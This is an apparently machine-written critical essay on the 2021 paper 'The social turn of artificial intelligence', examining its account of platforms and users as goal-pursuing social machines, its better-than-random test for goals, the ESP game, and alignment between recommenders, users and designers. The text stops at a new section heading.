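# "The social turn of artificial intelligence" by Nello Cristianini, Teresa Scantamburlo and James Ladyman

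## Where the paper came from, 1999 to 2020

*The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021) is an eight-page paper in the journal *AI & Society* by Nello Cristianini, Teresa Scantamburlo and James Ladyman. They argue that an online platform and its users can form a single machine that chooses its own actions and pursues a goal. The users may not share that goal, and the platform's designers may not have intended it.

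Their usual example is a video site, which people visit to find something to watch. The site's recommender system is software that learns from many users' choices and picks items to show each user. It steers towards more viewing or more advertising revenue, and to do this it relies on a stream of choices that no single viewer controls.

Cristianini is a machine-learning researcher, now Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Bath. Scantamburlo, at the University of Venice, works on AI and society. Ladyman is a philosopher of science at Bristol and the author of *Understanding Philosophy of Science*. The journal received their manuscript on 23 June 2021, put it online on 4 October 2021 and printed it in February 2023, so many people cite it as a 2023 paper. Most of its ideas are older. The authors took the idea of a social machine from research on the web and that of a goal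 from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

### Social machines

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the writer Mark Fischetti applied the phrase "social machine" to the web in their 1999 book *Weaving the Web*. They described a division of labour in which people do the creative work and "the machine does the administration". Palermos (2016), in *Social Machines*, quotes Berners-Lee on large connected groups acting as if they shared a bigger brain. In Scientific American's *The Web Turns 20*, Berners-Lee asked whether people could design social machines to do better science or to improve democracy. Hendler and Berners-Lee, in *From the Semantic Web to social machines*, told AI researchers that the age of social machines was only beginning and would need their help to grow.

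In *Social Machines*, Smart and Shadbolt considered the 1999 division of labour too strict. Human creativity often depends on tools (someone writing an academic paper thinks partly with the text on the page), so the creative work of people cannot be neatly separated from the administrative work of machines. They proposed that people and technology are both working parts of a process that belongs to the whole system. Their example is Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify galaxies using software that cannot do the job without them. Smart, Madaan and Hall kept the core of this definition in 2019 when they extended the idea to the Internet of Things, the network of connected physical devices.

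Cristianini and his co-authors changed the concept in two ways. They dropped the requirement that a social machine run on the web. They define it as any machine in which some of the parts are human beings, whom they call participants, each doing a specific subtask. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, the unpublished longer draft of the 2021 paper, starts with the assembly line. Ford's line cut the time to build a Model T from 12 hours to about 90 minutes, with machines doing some operations and people doing others. Any worker could stand at any station as long as each operation took the same time and gave the same result, and nobody on the line needed to know what the whole process produced.

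A bureaucracy such as a post office works similarly. Officials pass standard forms to one another under fixed rules, and no clerk determines what the organisation as a whole does. Web researchers Shadbolt, De Roure and colleagues also call social machines, in one sense, "as old as the hills".

The other change matters more for what came later. Smart and Shadbolt observed that researchers did not seem to count a system as a social machine if its users merely browse or consume. Cristianini and his co-authors treat these users as participants, whether or not they know it, because even someone who only watches videos supplies the recommender with watch times, clicks and ignored suggestions. Without this change, most users of a video site would not be part of the machine.

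### Purpose as something one can observe

For their 2021 argument, Cristianini and colleagues also needed a way to attribute a goal to something that has no mind. They found it in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a 1943 paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. In the draft, they quote its criterion that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow added that some machines and some living things act under continuous feedback from the goal, which corrects them as they go. An observer can apply the criterion by checking whether a system's behaviour tends towards some result, without referring to wishes or awareness.

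The test is permissive enough to include a thermostat, which has two actions and is the draft's simplest example of an agent that chooses what it does. Someone who thinks that purposes require a mind will therefore reject the first step of the argument, and the authors do not try to persuade that reader. They consider intelligence only in the sense of intelligent behaviour, and tighten the 1943 wording by requiring the behaviour to do better than random at bringing about an outcome.

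### The user and the recommender as two agents

Cristianini and Ladyman had at first modelled users as outside the machine. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) treated a recommender and its user as two agents with separate goals. In each round, the software chooses an action, such as which videos to show and in what order, and the user clicks or leaves. That response reveals something about the user's preferences and determines the software's reward. The software then updates its model of the user before the next round.

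Each agent chooses as decision theory prescribes. In a state sᵢ it works out, for every available action a, the expected utility

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) · U(a, sⱼ)

and takes the action for which this sum is largest. P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) is the probability, by the agent's own lights, that action a will lead to state sⱼ, and U(a, sⱼ) is what that result is worth to the agent. Suppose the software's utility is 1 for a click and 0 for anything else. The expected utility of showing a video is then simply the probability of a click, and the user's satisfaction counts only so far as it changes that probability. Burr and colleagues present the formula as an idealisation. People and programs both run short of time, memory and information, and both fall back on rules of thumb.

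The formula separates an agent's beliefs (P), its goals (U) and the set of actions available to it, and Burr and colleagues use this separation to classify the ways software can influence a user. Coercion changes the set of available actions. For example, a promotional video that the user cannot skip removes the option of going straight to the content. Deception distorts the user's estimate of an option's value, as when a misleading headline gets a click but the article disappoints. In trading, the software uses information about the user's goals to make an offer that benefits both sides, such as a relevant article that brings traffic to a news site. Nudging leaves the payoffs largely unchanged and exploits predictable biases, for example through a pre-selected default or a well-timed reminder.

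Nudging has the strongest evidence of the four. Burr and colleagues cite online experiments on 3.5 million people, in which messages matched to a personality trait got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

They also describe slower "second-order effects", in which months of use change the user's beliefs or utilities themselves, perhaps leading to more extreme opinions or a behavioural addiction. The evidence for this was thin in 2018, as they acknowledge in the case of addiction. On opinions, they cite a study by researchers working with Facebook, who found that the company's news feed algorithm reduced people's exposure to opposing views only slightly, and less than the make-up of their own networks did.

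They also ask what clicks reveal. In a 2012 experiment, researchers collected pairs of articles from six news outlets, including the BBC. Each pair came from the same "Top Stories" section on the same day, and one article was popular while the other was not. A program learned to score articles from the title and a short description, and could then predict, better than chance, which of two articles readers would choose. When the researchers used the scores to rank 33 outlets by their appeal to the BBC's audience, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* all ranked above the BBC, which raises the question of why those people don't just read the tabloids. Burr and colleagues suggest that the software may be learning what users cannot resist, which can differ from what they want. The result also fits more ordinary explanations. For example, a reader may pick an outlet for its reliability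 and then click on the most lurid story listed there.

In this model, the software observes and steers the user, who is part of its environment. The model includes only one program and one person. The millions of people who affect one another through the same recommender appear only as data from which the program learns.

### Scoring a whole society

Cristianini and Scantamburlo treated users as part of the machine in "On social machines for algorithmic regulation", which *AI & Society* published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. They were responding to the publisher and investor Tim O'Reilly, who had proposed in 2013 that governments regulate society through feedback loops instead of top-down rules. His model was the ride-hailing app, where passengers rate drivers and those with poor ratings lose their work without an inspector stepping in. Cristianini and Scantamburlo concluded that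 the parts needed to run a country this way already existed.

One part is the social machine, which they say designers can build from the top down or from the bottom up. In the top-down approach, a "social compiler" breaks a large job into small tasks and assigns each to a suitable person or program. In the bottom-up approach, the designer sets rules under which people pursuing their own ends produce the result the designer wants. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies this problem. Another part is the reputation system, in which users rate one another. On eBay, a top rating can raise the average price of the same item by 3%. Credit scores are a further part. In the American FICO score, payment history makes up 35% of the total and the amounts a person owes another 30%. Since landlords and employers may also ask for credit reports, people have reason to adjust their behaviour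 well beyond their borrowing. Combining these parts with a rule that compares each person's score with a target and automatically applies rewards or penalties creates a control loop that includes citizens.

Some governments had tried parts of this. The Chinese county of Suining gave each citizen 1,000 points and deducted 50 for a drunk-driving conviction and 35 for having a child without permission. It also sorted people into classes from A to D, but dropped the classes after criticism in the state media. China's national system used blacklists and no score. Cristianini and Scantamburlo did not count it as an autonomous social machine, because the incentives were not assigned by an algorithm. They thought O'Reilly's system would definitely be one.

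On autonomy, they worried that people in such a system would still feel they were choosing while whoever set the scoring rule steered their choices. People might also come to judge themselves and each other by the score. On social order, they feared that if a person's score depended on the scores of friends, everyone would have a reason to avoid low scorers, who would then sink further. Such a system could take hold without anyone deliberately adopting it, because a voluntary scheme becomes hard to refuse once most people have joined. They call this effect "gravitational pull" and give the example of ORCID numbers, which many journals now require of researchers. The numbers began as a way to tell apart authors with the same name, and they nudge researchers towards a scoring system. Cristianini and Scantamburlo say they set out to pose questions, not answer them. Their evidence comes from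 companies, credit bureaus and local trials, since nobody had yet run a whole society this way.

In a few paragraphs, the article also makes the claim that the 2021 paper would defend at length. It describes the recommenders of YouTube and Amazon as autonomous social machines whose goals none of their participants share. It also quotes a slogan from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does". Banks introduced credit scores to speed up lending decisions. If the scores ended up regulating how consumers behave, then by Beer's rule that is their purpose, whatever the banks intended.

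### The longer draft

*Social Machinery and Intelligence*, which the authors deposited in PhilArchive, an open archive for philosophy papers, is undated. The latest access date for a web page in its references is 10 January 2019, and two articles listed as "under review" came out in 2019, including the one on algorithmic regulation. The authors therefore wrote it in 2019, probably early in the year, more than two years before they submitted the published version. It runs to 29 pages with references. The published version is eight pages long and keeps much of the wording, but leaves out four discussions.

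The draft compares gig-work apps to application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats in which one program requests something from another, regardless of how the other carries out the request. Cristianini and colleagues took the comparison from a 2015 blog post by Peter Reinhardt, who had noticed that a programmer could now write a line of code that made a person do something. When a customer orders an Uber, the rest of the system works the same way whether a human or a robot drives the car. This makes drivers interchangeable and weakens their bargaining power. The published paper keeps the worry about replacement and low wages but omits the comparison that explained it.

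The published version also omits a passage on coordination through traces left in the environment, which biologists call stigmergy. An ant leaves a sign, other ants respond to it, and the colony behaves purposefully with no ant in charge. The draft described YouTube in the same way: each viewer's choice leaves a small trace, the recommender carries it to later viewers, and the result is both a list of trending videos and a well-annotated catalogue. This was the draft's most concrete account of how a system could acquire a direction without a central controller, and the published version is thinner without it. The published version still uses ant colonies as a comparison and mentions "swarming behaviour".

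The published paper also omits the draft's discussion of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle used in 1980 to argue against machine intelligence. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a manual. A standard reply is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system does. In the draft, the authors point out that the man, the manual and the stationery would together make a social machine, which with suitable design could even pursue goals. They decline to say whether it would understand anything. Their case rests on behaviour alone, so the cut did little to weaken it. The published reference list still includes several replies to Searle, but nothing by Searle himself.

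The draft's use of control theory was more useful. A controller measures the state of a system, compares it with a target and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does with a room. The authors found two such arrangements in a social machine. The designers try to control the whole system, while the system has to control its participants through the incentives it gives them. Only a few sentences on feedback loops and incentive schemes remain in the published paper.

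## The argument published in 2021: a platform and its users as one intelligent agent

The argument of *The social turn of artificial intelligence* consists mostly of definitions. A reader who accepts them will reach the conclusion quickly, so most of the room for disagreement lies in the definitions themselves. Cristianini and colleagues present the argument in prose. As numbered steps, it runs:

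1. An agent is any system that can choose among several actions, where at least one feature of its environment depends on the choice. Organisms, artefacts and organisations can all be agents.
2. An agent is autonomous if its own internal state, together with its past and present dealings with the environment, determines what it does. If an outside controller picks its actions, it is heteronomous.
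3. An autonomous agent has a goal if its choices do better than random, on average, at bringing about some outcome. That outcome is the goal.
4. An agent that autonomously makes informed choices in pursuit of a goal is intelligent. "Informed" means that something inside the agent varies with its environment and affects what it chooses.
5. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 restricts what the agent's parts are, so some of them can be people.
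6. Some online platforms, taken together with their users, choose their own actions and do better than random at outcomes such as keeping people watching.
7. Therefore some social machines are intelligent agents.

Only step 6 is about particular platforms. Step 2 concerns an agent's actions, whoever chose its goal. The paper gives the example of the American eel. Every American eel migrates to the Sargasso Sea, but each is autonomous because it finds its own way there according to its situation. Similarly, a company can set a platform's goal without making the platform less autonomous.

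### The "better than random" test

The authors state the test in words. It can also be written with the expected utility EU(a, s) of taking action a in state s. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let n be the number of actions available. The agent has the outcome that U measures as a goal if, averaged over the situations it meets,

Σₐ π(a | s) · EU(a, s) > (1/n) · Σₐ EU(a, s)

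The left side is what the agent's choices achieve, and the right side is what random choices would achieve. Suppose a site can show a viewer one of four videos, with click probabilities of 2%, 2%, 4% and 12%. Random picks would get a click 5% of the time. A crude recommender that shows the best video half the time and otherwise picks at random would get 8.5%, so it passes although it is far from optimal. If the viewer were equally likely to click on each video, the two sides would be equal and no way of choosing could pass. This is why "The social turn of artificial intelligence" adds that the same behaviour can be goal-driven in one environment and not in another.

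The test has a weakness that "The social turn of artificial intelligence" does not discuss. Nobody supplies U in advance, so an observer has to look for an outcome that fits. If an agent's choices make some outcome more likely than random choices would, the observer can set U to 1 for that outcome and 0 for everything else, and the agent passes. Almost any autonomous system that does not act at random therefore has a goal by this test, and most have many.

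### Mechanical Turk and YouTube

Most earlier work on social machines concerned crowdsourcing, in which someone splits a large job among many willing people. The authors' example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a customer posts a task, such as tagging photos or typing in data from handwritten receipts, and workers do it for a small payment. In the longer draft, Cristianini and colleagues note that each posting includes instructions, a time limit and a reward, and sometimes a qualifying test. The workers know what their task is but may not know why the customer wants the results. The site hands out the work and monitors it, but the customer decides what the machine as a whole does, which makes the machine heteronomous.

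YouTube gives its viewers no instructions. The company may set the overall goal, but no employee decides which video a particular person sees next. The system chooses it using its own records, so it is autonomous according to step 2.

This contrast depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine. In the draft, the authors call an excavator heteronomous because it needs a driver, but the excavator and driver together autonomous. By the same reasoning, Mechanical Turk and its customers together would be autonomous. The authors do not consider that case, and they give no general rule for deciding which people count as part of a machine.

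YouTube's recommender relies on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will choose from the choices of people with similar histories. As Cristianini and colleagues describe it, the process is a loop:

1. The site offers a viewer a selection of videos.
2. The viewer picks one or ignores them all. The software records the response, down to how long it had been since the viewer's last video. This is "implicit feedback", since the viewer never states a preference.
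3. The software uses the record to infer what this viewer likes and which viewers each video suits.
4. It arranges the next selection to make a click more likely. Sometimes it also tests different versions on different people to learn from their responses.
5. The viewer chooses from that selection, and the choice goes back into the record, where it affects what other viewers see.

The software therefore helps produce the behaviour it learns from. Part of its influence comes from nudging, for example in how a site asks people to accept a cookie, select a payment method or watch one more video. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman compare the participant's position to that of an animal in a Skinner box, a cage in which an experimenter controls what the animal can do and rewards it for pressing a lever.

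The loop can also reveal personality. Psychologists design questionnaires so that the pattern of answers measures a trait that no single question addresses, and the statistical method for this is item response theory. A platform that controls the options can treat each selection as a question and each click as an answer. "The social turn of artificial intelligence" cites a 2013 study that predicted private traits from people's digital records, and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used psychological profiles of Facebook users. It calls the information that a platform can extract "rudimentary", and gives no figures for how accurate it is or how much it helps anyone to persuade. The main argument doesn't depend on either, because to pass the test in step 3 the software only has to predict clicks somewhat better than chance, which it can do without any information about why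 people click.

### Where the intelligence lies, and the "social turn"

Cristianini and colleagues say that such a system has no homunculus, or little man inside who makes the decisions. They attribute its intelligence to the interaction of its parts, and compare it to an ant colony or a brain. Without viewers, the algorithm would have no choices to learn from, and no viewer knows or controls what the whole system recommends.

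This shows that the software depends on its users, but not that they are parts of the agent. A chess program that learned from records of human games depends on the people who played them, and few would call those people parts of the program. YouTube differs because its users continually supply new choices. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman say that the system "co-opts" its users by delegating to them decisions for which no algorithm exists. Still, one could place the users in the environment, as Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman did in 2018, and treat the same clicks as things the software observes. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour. In the draft, Cristianini and colleagues defend counting users as part of the agent on the ground that it helps people understand these systems differently. This modest claim is easier to accept than the claim that the users really are components.

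The wider boundary also explains the paper's title. The pioneers of AI expected an intelligent machine to be some version of an electronic computer. Such a machine would apparently have needed to understand goods to price them, or pictures to label them. Platform designers avoided this problem by breaking each task into small judgements and collecting them from people, who were often doing something else at the time. For example, someone who clears spam from an inbox is also training the spam filter. According to the draft, designers found this method "perhaps without intending it", and by the early 2000s a significant part of their work was designing the interaction with users. The "social turn" refers to this change in how engineers build AI, with human judgement as a working part of the machine, and not to AI systems adopting society's values.

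### The ESP game

The fullest example in *The social turn of artificial intelligence* is the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish put online in August 2003, when programs were still poor at recognising what a picture showed. As von Ahn and Dabbish explain in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), the server pairs strangers at random and shows both the same image. They cannot communicate, and each types guesses until both have typed the same word. They then score points and move on to the next image, with 2.5 minutes to get through 15. The players are told to "think like each other" rather than to describe the image, but the image is all they have in common, so the matching word usually describes it. That word becomes a label for the image, and later pairs who see the same image cannot use it, so they have to find new ones.

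The players want points, and the system as a whole accumulates labelled images. Cristianini and colleagues treat this drift towards better-labelled data as the system's goal and compare it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. In the draft they were more cautious about its autonomy, writing that the game could easily be made autonomous if the system chose players and images so as to label as many photos as possible. The real server met their definition to a small extent, because its later choices depended on earlier play. It first drew images at random, but it brought each one back until players kept passing on it.

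The authors write that experiments showed 5,000 people producing accurate labels for more than 400 million images in a month. No such experiment took place. Von Ahn and Dabbish measured how fast people played, an average of 3.89 labels a minute per pair, and calculated what would happen if 5,000 people were playing at every hour of the day. Five thousand people make 2,500 pairs, so

2,500 × 3.89 × 1,440 minutes ≈ 14.0 million labels a day.

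At that rate, the 425 million images that Google then indexed would each get one label in just over 30 days, which agrees with the 31 days that von Ahn and Dabbish give. The results from the first four months were much smaller:

| | Projection | Observed, 9 August to 10 December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 5,000 at any moment | 13,630 in total |
| Labels per day | about 14 million | about 10,000 |
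| Total labels | 425 million | 1,271,451 |
| Images labelled | 425 million | 293,760 |

The real players contributed about 93 labels each. At that average, labelling Google's images once would have taken about 4.6 million people. The projection was not absurd, since von Ahn and Dabbish found more than 100,000 people on a single gaming site one weekday afternoon, but the ESP game never came near it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that the game had collected over 50 million labels from at least 200,000 players by July 2008. The mistake appears in both the draft and the published version of Cristianini and colleagues' paper.

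The mistake does little harm to the argument, which needs only one working example of any size. The quality of the labels matters more, because the authors say the game produces "high-quality annotation". Von Ahn and Dabbish had 15 people judge 20 images with six labels each. On average, the judges said they would use 5.1 of an image's six labels to describe it to someone who could not see it, and they found only 0.1 irrelevant. The labels were accurate, at least in this small sample.

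The labels were also predictable. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) describe a program that played Google's version of the game without looking at the images. It guessed from how common each label was and how often it had appeared alongside the off-limits words. When "car" and "suv" were off-limits, it tried "wheels", then "vehicle", and matched on "truck". Over 205 games, it matched its human partner on 69% of images, and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word. Each additional label also carried less information, from an average of 9.2 bits for the first to 7.5 for the fifth. A label drawn uniformly at random from all the words in use would have carried 12.3 bits.

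Jain and Parkes use game theory to explain this. In their model, each player decides whether to think only of common words (low effort) or to consider all the words that fit the image (high effort), and then chooses the order in which to type them. If players want to match quickly, low effort with the most common words first is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. Making rare words more valuable to the players can produce a high-effort equilibrium instead, under certain assumptions about word frequencies and payoffs.

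The designers wanted informative labels, but their scoring rule drew players towards obvious ones. This supports the paper's thesis better than the paper's own account of the game does, because the system moved towards a result that neither its players nor its designers intended.

### Side effects and equilibria

Cristianini and colleagues identify a system's goal using Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. They cite his *What is cybernetics?* (2002), an address he gave at the University of Valladolid, and define an autonomous agent's purpose as "the net effect of its choices". Beer calls the maxim a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention" in a passage that Downes quotes in *POSIWID* (2026). Quality Digest quotes Beer as saying that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions".

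Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected in 2025 that the maxim does not distinguish between a system's aims, failures and side effects. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry people, and a cancer hospital that cures only two-thirds of its patients still aims to cure as many as it can. Many readers replied that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should suspect a hidden purpose. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agrees that one should consider this, but objects that the maxim presents it as the only possible explanation.

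The better-than-random test works better on his examples than the slogan does. Buses on randomly chosen routes would burn about as much fuel, so the emissions do not come from choosing the routes well. A hospital that picked treatments at random would lose more patients, so their deaths are not its goal. The test works less well when the same choices produce both the intended result and a side effect. If outrage keeps people watching, a recommender that does better than random at increasing watch time will also do better than random at spreading outrage. Both are part of the net effect of its choices, and the paper's definitions give no way to single out one of them as the goal.

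A stricter test would be to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the system finds another. If outrage stopped holding viewers' attention, software trained on watch time would switch to whatever did hold it rather than finding new ways to make people angry. The 1943 paper on purpose suggested a similar idea by emphasizing feedback from the goal. Cristianini and colleagues do not use such a test, but they could add it without changing the rest of their argument.

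In the draft, Cristianini and colleagues also equated a system's goal with its Nash equilibrium. This makes sense when designers have used mechanism design to make the equilibrium the result they want, but the prisoner's dilemma shows why it is doubtful as a general definition. Two suspects must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both confess, five years each. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both confess and serve ten years between them instead of two. It would be strange to call this the pair's goal. Cristianini and colleagues might accept it anyway, since the draft quotes a warning by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that a system may keep returning to a state that people consider undesirable. But if the sentences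 changed so that silence was the better choice for each suspect, both would stay silent, and nothing would push them back towards confessing.

Some games also have several equilibria. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that ESP players might agree to type "a" for every image. Without off-limits words or other safeguards, this would be an equilibrium too, because anyone who typed something else would fail to match their partner. So one cannot tell from the equilibrium alone whether the game's goal is to produce good labels or useless ones. Cristianini and colleagues left the Nash equilibrium out of the published paper.

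### Thermostats and assembly-line workers

By the draft's definitions, a thermostat is autonomous and an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions is not. This seems backwards, because the worker can notice a crooked part, slow down or quit, whereas the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off by a rule that somebody else built in. A partial answer is that the definitions classify roles rather than people. The worker makes no choice among actions while following instructions on the line, but the same person is autonomous again during a lunch break. However, step 1 defines an agent as something that can choose among actions, so it is unclear how a worker in this role counts as an agent at all. The published paper keeps the same definitions but replaces the thermostat with a personalised video site and the assembly-line worker with a bureaucrat who always performs the same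 actions as directed, which makes the examples sound less odd.

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman do not answer these objections directly. Judging from how they describe their project, they would probably reply that their definitions are operational, meaning that an observer can check whether they apply without making any claim about minds, and that calling a thermostat autonomous therefore does not imply that it has freedom or understanding. They aim to give people who design and regulate platforms a shared terminology based on "standard operational conceptions of intelligence and goal-driven behaviour", and would presumably judge the terms by whether they help with that work.

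This reply deals with the thermostat fairly well but is less successful with side effects, because an operational definition should let two observers of the same system agree on its goal. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman variously describe the goal of video and social media recommenders as increasing traffic, earning advertising revenue, retaining participants and maximising the time people spend. These often go together, but a site could raise its advertising revenue by showing more adverts and lose viewers as a result. A regulator would then need to know which goal the system was pursuing.

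## The paper on alignment: whose goals a platform pursues and who can control it

*The social turn of artificial intelligence* has one three-sentence subsection on value alignment. In it, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman ask whether the utilities of the participants and the whole social machine agree when both are modelled as rational agents. They add that earlier work had identified a mismatch between a user's goals and an AI system's as a problem. Their examples are YouTube and Facebook, which might want users to spend more time, and Amazon, which might want them to spend more money, while the users want something else.

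Cristianini and colleagues do not say in this subsection how far apart the goals are or how to bring them together. In the draft, they gave sharper examples. A YouTube viewer may want as much entertainment as possible in as little time as possible. In an online shop, the two sides may even be "anti-aligned", because each wants the better bargain.

The subsection's only source on alignment is *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They proposed that a robot treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, and act cautiously in situations they had not foreseen. Their work concerns the gap between what designers want and what they write down, but Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman cite it for a different problem, a gap between users and a system.

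### Users, system and designers

The draft separates the two problems. In its example of a video service, the users want entertainment, the system maximises click-through rates, and the designers may want to find "relevant and beneficial content". Junk videos that attract clicks would serve the system's goal but not the users' or the designers'. Similarly, a news aggregator can maximise clicks without favouring true stories. The published paper still says that a system's goals can differ from those of its designers, but it omits the video example.

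In the draft, "designers" covers both engineers who want good videos and executives who want revenue. If clicks bring in revenue, junk videos may serve the executives' goal but not the engineers'.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a related distinction between direct and social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In the paper's example, a developer called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. The same software, with the same effects, can be a failure of either kind. It is a failure of direct alignment if the polarisation dismays Mark, because he gave the system too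 narrow a goal, and of social alignment if he knows about it and carries on.

Social alignment also covers people who never use the platform. A viewer might enjoy a feed full of false rumours about a neighbour, and the site might profit from it. The site's goals and the viewer's would then agree, but the neighbour would be harmed. The 2021 subsection compares only the platform and its users, so it would not cover this harm, although the paper discusses effects on society elsewhere.

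Social alignment is harder to define because people disagree about what society should want. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method can combine individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking unless one person dictates it. So they ask only that a system not contradict the choices people generally agree on. For a video site, this might rule out promoting violence, but it would not settle how much political content to recommend.

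### Turning a goal into rules

A designer who knows the desired result must still find rules that will produce it. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman call this the micro–macro problem, a term from sociology. The designer can change what the interface offers and rewards, but the overall result depends on how millions of people respond to the rules and to one another. The paper gives the example of social network executives who want to prevent outrageous content but have no general method for finding incentives that would prevent it.

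Auctions are an exception, thanks to mechanism design. The paper mentions eBay without explaining how its auctions work. The simplest related case is a second-price auction with sealed bids, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana values a lamp at $50, Ben at $40 and Cara at $30. If all three bid honestly, Ana wins, pays $40 and gains $10.

Ana cannot do better with any other bid. The table shows what would happen if she bid differently, both when Ben bids $40 and when he values the lamp more and bids $55. Cara bids $30 in every case.

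| Ana's bid | Ben bids $40 | Ben bids $55 |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | Loses, gains nothing | Loses, gains nothing |
| $50 (honest) | Wins, pays $40, gains $10 | Loses, gains nothing |
| $60 | Wins, pays $40, gains $10 | Wins, pays $55, loses $5 |

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let v be what the lamp is worth to a bidder and b the highest bid from anyone else. Winning brings v − b and losing brings 0, so the bidder wants to win when b is below v and lose when it is above. Bidding v achieves this without any knowledge of the other bids. Bidding any other amount never helps, because it can only make the bidder miss a profitable win or win at a loss. If everyone bids honestly, the lamp goes to the person who values it most, which is what the designer wants.

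An eBay auction is similar. A bidder enters a maximum, and the site automatically raises their bid only as far as needed to stay ahead. With a $1 increment, Ana would pay $41. But bidders can see the current price and raise their maximum until a fixed closing time, so some wait until the last seconds to bid to avoid provoking a rival. Another lamp may also be for sale tomorrow, which is a reason to bid less today.

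The paper says that eBay's goal is to identify who will pay most, while each user's goal is to hide that information and pay as little as possible. This description better fits an auction in which winners pay their own bids. Under the second-price rule, Ana loses nothing by revealing her limit, and the seller gets $40 rather than $50. Good rules can therefore reduce a conflict between participants and the system. They work here because the desired result is precise and we know what kind of interest everyone has in it. A video recommender has neither advantage. Its designers may not agree on what a good selection of videos is, and viewers don't submit bids showing what each video is worth to them.

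### Who sets the goal

The paper gives two accounts of where a platform's goal comes from. It introduces recommenders as systems that pursue an "externally set goal", perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue, and choose only their own actions. It concludes that the relevant goals are "the emergent goals of the overall system", not those of the designers or the participants, and that these goals may drift as different people join.

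These accounts are compatible if "goal" has two meanings. Engineers choose a target, such as clicks, and train the software to increase it, but outcomes that nobody chose can also count as goals under the paper's better-than-random test. Cristianini and colleagues come close to this reading in the draft, where they say that designers may choose a system's overall utility, but that outside a few special cases nothing guarantees that the intended goal will become the actual one.

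The paper's claim about control is harder to defend. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman raise the possibility that nobody controls these systems, "not even the designers", and ask whether a company should have to prevent fake news on a system it "cannot steer". One way to test the claim is to look at what happens when a company changes the system's target.

In 2012, YouTube changed its search and suggestions to favour videos that would keep people watching. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it explained that the earlier system had been designed to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks even if people then abandoned them. It gave the example of "cleavage thumbnails". "We want users to watch more and click less," said Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's director of engineering, in a report by MediaPost (2012).

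Views had fallen by 28% since December, according to MediaPost, while time spent on YouTube had grown by 57%, to more than 61 billion minutes in March 2012. Softpedia reported that the average time spent on each video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, but that total time on the site had fallen. Softpedia's account fits the short-term figures better, since 28% fewer views at 17% more minutes each would mean about 16% less viewing. MediaPost's 57% may cover a longer period. In later years, according to Business Insider, YouTube said that watch time grew by 50% a year, though the change of target may not have caused all of that growth.

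YouTube was therefore able to steer its system away from clicks and towards longer viewing, but it had less success controlling what people watched. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's executives were trying to address a "content problem" and talking about rewarding videos for responsibility. It is unclear how much of that problem came from the watch-time target. Critics said that recommendations led people to extreme videos, but later studies found that viewers often reached them through subscriptions and links from other sites.

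Facebook had a similar experience after it changed its news feed in January 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to posts that people would comment on and share. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that publishers and political parties had responded with more outrage in their posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook's staff found that removing part of the formula would help, and the company removed it for posts on health and civic matters. But according to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other posts if it would significantly reduce interactions.

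This illustrates the micro–macro problem well, because the parties adapted to the new rule in a way that Facebook had not wanted. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this kind of feedback between ranking and users, and studies how the weight on popularity affects engagement, misinformation and polarisation. Facebook still had some control over the outcome, because it had found a way to reduce the harm, though it was reluctant to accept the downsides. Both cases suggest that companies have a lot of control over the target, and much less over how people respond to it.

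### What users say they want

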